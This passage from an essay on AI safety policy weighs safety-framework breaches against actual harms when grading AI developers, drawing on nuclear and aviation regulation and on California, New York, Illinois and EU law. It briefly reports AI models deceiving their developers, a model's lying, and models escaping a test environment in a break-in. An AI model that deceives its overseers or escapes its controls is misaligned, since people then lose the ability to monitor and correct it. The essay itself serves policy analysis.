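Williams gave a partial reply with the case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We feel sorry for the driver, but we also think he has a special relation to the death, and we would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses Susan Wolf's argument that there is a virtue in taking responsibility for the results of one's actions beyond what justice strictly requires. A company largely controls how it treats the people it has hurt, so a rater can mark Birch down for fighting the families or hiding its logs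 without marking it down for bad luck.

Outsiders can also check harms more easily than breaches. The public knows about Grok Code Fast 1's lying, GPT-5.3-Codex's missing safeguard and Anthropic's contractor gap only because the companies disclosed them. Anyone could count the Grok images on X, and a family can report a death without a company's permission. But confirming that a chatbot caused a death is harder than confirming the death itself, as the Raine case shows, and some serious harms, such as the theft of a model, may leave no visible victim. Still, a lawsuit over a death can force a company to hand over its records, which outsiders can seldom get after a harmless breach.

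Another argument for giving harms more weight is that companies can write rules that are trivial to follow. Gallagher thinks this has already happened with Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to satisfy California's law. By her account, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

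One reply is to weigh each breach by the protection that the public lost, so that breaking a trivial rule barely affects a company's rating. This works, but it gives up part of the appeal of judging companies by broken rules, which was that a rater didn't have to decide how safe is safe enough. A rater who can judge how much protection each rule gave could ignore the promises and grade the precautions directly. A broken promise would then matter mainly as a sign of whether to believe the company's other promises.

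The last argument, that harm proves a procedure has failed, is often wrong. If 8% of patients die from an operation, some will die even though their surgeons were right to operate. A harm rate above the predicted one is much better evidence. Three or more deaths in ten such operations would happen only about 4% of the time if the 8% figure were correct, so a hospital with that record should doubt either its surgeons or its figure. Developers seldom publish a forecast of how many users a product will hurt, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare the harms with.

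### Paying afterward or following rules beforehand

Economists ask the more practical question of how to prevent the most harm at a reasonable cost. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares making people pay for the harm they cause with making them follow safety rules beforehand, and identifies four factors that determine which works better. The last column of the table applies these factors to AI.

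| Factor | Liability works better when | Rules work better when | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the authorities | The authorities know more | The company usually knows more |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what it owns | Able to pay for most injuries, but not for a pandemic |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who hurt them | The company may escape being sued | Good for the Grok images, poorer for a weapon made with several tools |
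| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts seldom have to act | Checking compliance is cheap | Inspecting every developer would be expensive |

On this analysis, liability suits most injuries to chatbot users, and rules suit weapons and loss of control. Shavell similarly argued that, in older industries, activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that neither method alone reduces risk enough and that using both is generally better.

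Shavell was thinking of rules set by a public authority, whereas AI companies write the safety frameworks that are supposed to restrain them. His argument therefore supports counting breaches of a framework only where its rules resemble those a competent regulator would write.

### What counting breaches rewards

A scorecard that counted breaches would reward companies that promise little, as xAI's absence from Stein-Perlman's list of integrity incidents suggests. A company that has made promises could protect its record by weakening a rule it would otherwise break.

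Anthropic's rewriting of its policy in February 2026 is the best-known example of a weakened promise, though the company's motives are disputed. Karnofsky explains that people generally understood the old policy to require security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves once models passed the next thresholds. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of passing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

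Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have badly damaged the company, and he thought the public would have gained little. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but the pressure is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count breaches. The more a company would be hurt by declaring a threshold crossed, the more tempting it is to find that a model falls just short, and outsiders who can't check the finding will see no breach. OpenAI faced a similar temptation over GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy.

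Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Critics saw a broken promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the abandoned commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

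The old policy had an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point out that invoking it would have given the company a reason to argue that it was adding little risk, even if it was adding a lot. They thought it better for Anthropic to drop the pause openly than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused, which they already thought likely.

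Grading companies against the strongest policy they have ever published, to stop them from weakening their rules, would discourage ambitious policies. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version of Anthropic's policy if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonorable. He also gives evidence that ambitious promises can work. He believes the policy made Anthropic's weapons filters harder to get around. He is less sure about the policy's security rules, which drew attention to preventing the theft of models and perhaps away from ordinary security.

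A fairer approach would judge a weakened rule by how much protection was lost and when the company changed it. Anthropic announced its change before declaring that any model had crossed the relevant thresholds, although it expected its models to reach them soon. OpenAI's late reinterpretation of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex looks worse.

### What counting harms rewards

Counting harms favors companies that keep poor logs and, unless the rater adjusts for exposure, companies with few users. A rater can reduce the advantage of poor logs by recording a company's harms as unknown instead of zero when the company doesn't search for them.

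Attackers' choice of targets is harder to correct for. Attackers presumably prefer the most capable models, so a developer with mediocre models can have weak safeguards for years without incident. Its record then becomes a poor guide just when it matters most, as its models catch up and begin to attract attackers. Hiring people to attack every company's models under the same conditions would give a fairer comparison than waiting for real attacks.

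Companies may also avoid the people they are most likely to be blamed for hurting. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania led doctors and hospitals to select patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. A developer that wanted to keep suicides off its record could make its chatbot end any conversation about despair. This might protect some users, but it would abandon others who had nobody else to talk to.

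### Credit for disclosure

A rater who counts breaches can avoid punishing honesty by penalizing hidden breaches more heavily than disclosed ones, but this works well only if outsiders have a decent chance of discovering what a company hides. Suppose a company finds a breach and expects to lose 2 points if it publishes it. If a hidden breach has a 10% chance of being exposed, the company does better by hiding it unless the penalty for an exposed breach is more than 20 points, ten times as large. If the chance is only 1%, the penalty has to be more than a hundred times as large, which hardly any grading scale allows. The heavier penalty would also have to apply to breaches that the company should have found, or companies would do better by not looking.

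Raters can also penalize companies for having no rule, for instance by scoring a missing safeguard as badly as a broken promise to provide one. This removes the advantage of having no rule, but somebody then has to decide which rules every developer needs. Gallagher compares the problem to accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards for American companies and a federal regulator oversees the board. No such institution exists yet for AI, but she cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for a similar system, in which private bodies would work out technical methods under government license.

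Aviation has gone further in protecting people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their errors, but many were reluctant to report them to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, and it removes the names.

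The FAA waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, provided the pilot committed no crime, had no accident, and has had a clean record for the previous five years. The scheme gives weight to both breach and harm, since the FAA will not forgive even an honest, promptly reported breach if it caused an accident. NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

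The FAA makes a similar offer to airlines, and it has gone wrong at least once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 jets on almost 60,000 flights without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. The disclosure gave it cover to keep flying the same jets for about another week, with an FAA supervisor's approval. Six of them turned out to have cracks. Nobody was hurt, but the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty the following year.

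AI companies have only part of such a system. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected violations of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but under the version from before the rewrite, the reports went to the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer. An outside body like NASA would be more independent, but it would struggle to keep developers anonymous, because only about a dozen have safety frameworks and a description of the lapse might identify the company. Protection for inadvertent breaches could have covered Anthropic's contractor gap, which began with a wrong setting, but it wouldn't have covered xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, because xAI already had the test result.

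## How nuclear regulation and AI law weigh breach against harm

The FAA won't forgive a breach that caused an accident, but it has no common scale for measuring breaches and accidents. The nuclear industry has had one since 1990. AI laws in three American states and the European Union now attach consequences to both breaches and harms, though less neatly.

### The nuclear event scale

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) to communicate how serious an event was, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). The European Nuclear Society describes each level as about ten times as severe as the one below.

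| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellós, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Minor problems with safety equipment |
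| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance |

Raters score an event separately on its effect on people and the environment, the damage to the barriers that keep radioactive material under control, and the damage to defense in depth, meaning the layers of safeguards that should prevent an accident even when one of them fails. The event gets the highest of the three ratings.

The barrier criterion matters because a serious accident can cause little harm. Half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but most of the radioactive material stayed inside the building, and the accident had little or no detectable effect on public health. A scale based only on injuries would have rated it near the bottom. The nearest AI equivalent may be the theft or escape of a dangerous model that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

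An event that only weakened the defenses can't be rated above level 3, however close it came to disaster. Up to that level, the rating depends on how bad the worst outcome could have been and how many independent layers of safety remained. The IAEA manual uses a related method for running reactors, and otherwise combines the two factors roughly as follows.

| Worst possible outcome | More than three layers left | Three left | Two left | One or none left |
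|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 to 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Level 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Level 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raters can raise a rating by one level for aggravating factors, such as bad procedures, a poor safety culture or one cause that disabled several safeguards at once, but they can't go above the highest number in the row.

INES is a communication tool, and Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns that the scale isn't meant for comparing the safety of plants, operators or countries. Somebody grading AI developers wants to compare operators, so the scale needs some changes first.

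### The American regulator's four factors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does judge operators. In deciding how serious a violation was, it considers:

- the actual consequences for safety
- the potential consequences
- the effect on the NRC's ability to oversee the plant
- whether the violation was willful

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts violations into four severity levels. It says Levels I and II generally involve "actual or high potential consequences" for public health and safety, so a violation can be placed in the top two levels without having hurt anyone.

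The NRC rates most lapses at operating reactors by color instead of severity level. The color depends on how much the lapse raised the yearly probability of core damage. An increase below one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything above that is red. The broken backup pump in the earlier example, which added 15 in a million, would be yellow. A lapse can be red even if it causes no accident, so this system has no equivalent of the INES cap.

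The NRC says its findings can also include a plant's failure to meet "self-imposed standards", even when the plant broke no regulation, though the finding's color still depends on the risk. Such a failure is the closest nuclear counterpart to an AI company breaking its own safety framework.

The color ratings don't cover actual harm, willfulness or obstruction of the regulator, so the NRC handles those in a separate process. A false statement to an inspector may have no calculable effect on the chance of a meltdown. But the NRC can't watch every valve, so it relies on plants to tell it the truth. Outsiders rely on AI companies in much the same way, and have less power to check what the companies tell them.

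When the NRC sets a fine in that separate process, it also gives the plant credit for finding the problem and for fixing it promptly. A plant that earns both credits normally pays nothing, a plant that earns one pays the base amount, and a plant that earns neither pays double that.

### What a hole in a reactor lid cost

The corrosion found in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002 tested both systems. The NRC describes the resulting hole as the near-failure of one of three barriers between the fuel and the environment, but it caused no accident or radioactive release.

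Published lists of INES ratings usually put Davis-Besse at level 3, the highest level available to it. A rough calculation suggests that this was about right. Suppose that every level is exactly ten times as severe as the one below, so that a level 5 accident has a severity of 10^5. At the analysts' 6-in-1,000 chance of core damage, and if core damage would have meant another Three Mile Island, the expected severity was

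0.006 × 10^5 = 600,

which lies between level 2 (100) and level 3 (1,000). If it would have meant another Chernobyl, the expected severity was 60,000, nearly level 5, and the cap made the event look far too mild. Davis-Besse had a strong containment building, which Chernobyl lacked, so the first figure is probably closer.

In April 2005 the NRC proposed fining the plant's operator, a FirstEnergy subsidiary, $5.45 million. It was the largest single fine the agency had ever proposed, according to the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). According to Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks corporate penalties, $5 million was for running the reactor with a leak, which the NRC had rated red, and $110,000 was for giving the agency incomplete and inaccurate information, a Severity Level I violation. The rest was made up of smaller fines, including one for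 failing to find and correct the damage promptly.

The deception cost the operator more than the small fine for bad information. The NRC's penalty letter, *EA-05-071*, concluded that the operator had willfully misinformed the agency and that this had helped keep the damaged plant running. The Justice Department then brought its own case. According to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*, the operator admitted in a $28 million settlement that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to run beyond the end of 2001. The operator had to pay with its own money, not its customers'.

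The two penalties totaled $33.45 million, about 84% of it from the settlement over false statements. The plant also stayed shut for about two years, which must have cost far more than either penalty. So a breach that hurt nobody was very expensive, first because of the lost protection and then because the company lied about it.

### The state laws on AI

California's SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek penalties for a breach without showing that anyone was hurt. The law (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws) requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

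The fine must depend on the severity of the violation, but the AI law doesn't define severity or specify whether a safeguard that was off for a year counts as one violation or many. American law treats each day of a continuing nuclear violation as a separate one, so the total fine can be much larger. The AI law applies in full only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

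Harm counts for much more in the rules on reporting. A developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell the relevant authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. There are four kinds:

- someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk (over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage) materializes and does harm
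- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Among the incidents that SB 53 requires AI companies to report, only deception by a model counts without harm, and the law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. If a thief copied a company's best model, the company therefore wouldn't have to report the theft under this law until someone was hurt as a result. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage.

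The Hugging Face break-in fits none of the four categories well. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category might cover it if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. OpenAI could reply that the models were mostly looking for answers to a hacking test.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 went further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

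New York's lawmakers retreated in the same way. The governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier version, as the National Law Review describes it, would have required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorized use of a model, and critical failures of technical or administrative controls. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces these with California's four categories. It is stricter than California's law, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

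Illinois also copied the four categories, but its law has the best means of finding breaches that hurt nobody. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, including the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, and recommend improvements. The company can't tie the auditor's pay to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the first such mandate in the country.

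Without an auditor, a state may be able to punish a breach but have no way to learn of it. Anthropic's classifier gap would not have been a reportable incident in any of the three states. If Anthropic's legally required framework had promised those filters, California could have sought a fine for the months after its law took effect, but only if the company or a whistleblower had told the state about the gap. Developers must regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and these might mention such a gap if the company knew about it.

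None of the three laws makes compliance a defense in other cases. Their duties add to a company's other legal duties, so a family can still sue over a death even if the company fully followed its framework. But the family can't sue under these laws because only the attorney general can enforce them.

### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident more broadly than the American laws do. The definition covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to even a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A case like Adam Raine's in Europe could qualify if the chatbot contributed to the death, even if nobody had broken a safety framework. The Grok images could qualify as violations of fundamental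 rights.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft or self-copying of a model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

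Under the Code, if a near miss suggests that the risk from a model may no longer be acceptable, the company must reassess its framework and check whether it has followed it. This is more than the American laws require, but the company doesn't have to report every near miss, so the regulator may not hear about one until much later.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
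| Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No automatic one; the Commission can fine breaches of the Act |
| Does a single death have to be reported? | Only in certain cases, such as loss of control | Same as California | Same as California | Usually, if AI contributed |
| Near misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California | Same as California | Can trigger a review of the framework |
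| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |

The Code is voluntary, so breaking a promise made under it isn't automatically illegal. But the Commission must consider those promises when it sets a fine, along with the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. The fine can be up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, three hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

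### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. SB 53 has applied since January, but nobody seems to have brought a public case under it, despite the Midas Project's allegations about GPT-5.3-Codex and later models.

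California's November suit against OpenAI relies on older law. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI has pointed to its technical reports, notices to the affected organizations and stronger safeguards (Digital Compliance Bureau, *California v. OpenAI*).

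The state may have chosen older law partly for practical reasons. California's unfair competition law covers deceptive claims of every kind, and a court that finds a public nuisance can order a company to end it. But the unfair competition law generally allows no more than $2,500 per violation, so the state would need 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. In this suit, OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its own policies helps to show that it deceived the public, while the break-ins help to show that it endangered the public, and the state hasn't had to decide which matters more.

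### A rule for grading developers

A rater can borrow from both nuclear systems. The rule below is only a candidate, and its numbers are judgment calls.

The score for actual harm should run from 0 to 7, with one death at level 4, ten at level 5, a hundred at level 6, and a thousand or more at level 7. Lesser harms count as fractions of a death, so a serious injury might be level 3. Following INES, the score should also count a dangerous model that has escaped or been stolen, even before it hurts anyone.

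A reviewer can score lost protection separately with the INES table, based on the worst harm the safeguard was meant to prevent and the number of independent safeguards that remained. If no harm occurred, the score can't go above 3. Breaking a rule that protected nobody scores 0, however clear the breach.

The second score also depends on the company's conduct. It goes up one level if the company knew about the breach and went ahead, or hid it, and down one level if the company published a lapse that outsiders couldn't have seen. This adjustment comes after the cap because the cap is meant to limit guesses about what might have happened, and a lie is something the company actually did. A company that knowingly removes its last safeguard can therefore reach 4.

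Assessors should publish both the harm score and the breach score. Readers interested in the victims can look at the harm score, while those trying to predict the next accident will care more about the breach score. If a single number is unavoidable, assessors should use the higher one, as INES does. To compare companies of different sizes, they should divide the harm by exposure before scoring it.

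The scores in this table are illustrative.

| Case | Harm | Lost protection | Conduct | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier gap | 0 (none found) | 3 | −1 for publishing it | Harm 0, protection 2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 (none known) | 2 | +1 for knowing, −1 for publishing | Harm 0, protection 2 |
| Grok images | 5 | 0 | None | Harm 5, protection 0 |

Anthropic's filters guarded against biological weapons, a hazard that belongs in the top row of the INES table. With the filters off, the main safeguard left was the model's own training to refuse, so the lapse gets a 3 before the discount. If the vendors' vetting of contractors counted as another safeguard, the final score would drop to 1.

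OpenAI's missing safeguard was supposed to stop a model that worked against the company, a hazard that also belongs in the top row. I count monitoring after the fact and the model's limited ability to act alone as two remaining layers, though OpenAI had no robust test of that ability. If OpenAI's reading of the disputed clause is right, the company broke no rule and scores 0.

The Grok images show how much a harm score can depend on the rate used to convert one kind of harm into another. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that 180,000 of them showed real women who hadn't consented. If 10,000 such images are as bad as one death, the harm is equivalent to 18 deaths, which scores 5. The score rises to 6 if 1,000 images equal one death and falls to 4 if it takes 100,000. Few people would be comfortable choosing among these rates, but a rater who combines images and deaths in one grade implicitly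 chooses one. The protection score is 0 if no xAI rule covered the images, and could be 3 if the company's promise to refuse criminal requests did.

The results seem broadly sensible. The images rank worst for victims, and both harmless breaches are still penalized. xAI's earlier release of a model above its limit on lying would score 0 for lost protection and gain a level because the company knew, which also seems about right.

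### Where the rule gives doubtful answers

The rule ignores how long a safeguard was missing. One could subtract a level for each tenfold reduction in time, so that a three-day lapse would score two levels below a year-long one. Counting safeguards is harder because the nuclear method assumes they are independent. One prompt might get past both a model's training and the filter that backs it up, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that is possible.

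A company that promises nothing also gets a protection score of 0, so xAI may lose no points here for having no clear rule about sexual images. Scoring a missing safeguard the same way as a broken promise, as suggested earlier, would fix this.

The biggest problem is the cap at level 3, which by the rule's own arithmetic equals a tenth of a death. If a safeguard protects against a pandemic that would kill a million people, level 3 is the right score for losing it only if the chance of disaster was one in ten million. At one in 10,000, the expected toll is a hundred deaths, which is level 6. The top of the scale has the same problem, because a thousand deaths and a million deaths both score 7.

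Without either limit, the protection score would be

level of the worst harm + log₁₀(probability of that harm).

For Davis-Besse this gives 5 − 2.2 = 2.8, close to its actual rating. A million deaths would be level 10, so a lapse would score 7 if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing them, 4 if the chance were one in a million, and 1 if it were one in a billion. Nobody knows which of these is closest for Anthropic's missing filters. This is a good reason for a cap in ordinary cases, since the grade would otherwise mostly reflect the rater's guess.

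But a cap is tolerable in nuclear power partly because the industry can learn from its accidents. After Three Mile Island, regulators could see that they had taken the 1977 stuck valve at Davis-Besse too lightly. If the harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems, nobody will be able to correct the grade.

For safeguards against harms of that kind, I think the cap should be removed. A rater could follow the NRC's red findings and give the worst mark to any breach that leaves one safeguard or none, whether or not harm resulted. Good scores elsewhere would not offset that mark. Companies would dispute which harms count as irreversible. They would also have more reason to conclude that their models fall just short of the dangerous threshold, a pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, so the mark would be of little use unless someone outside the company decided whether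 a model had crossed it.
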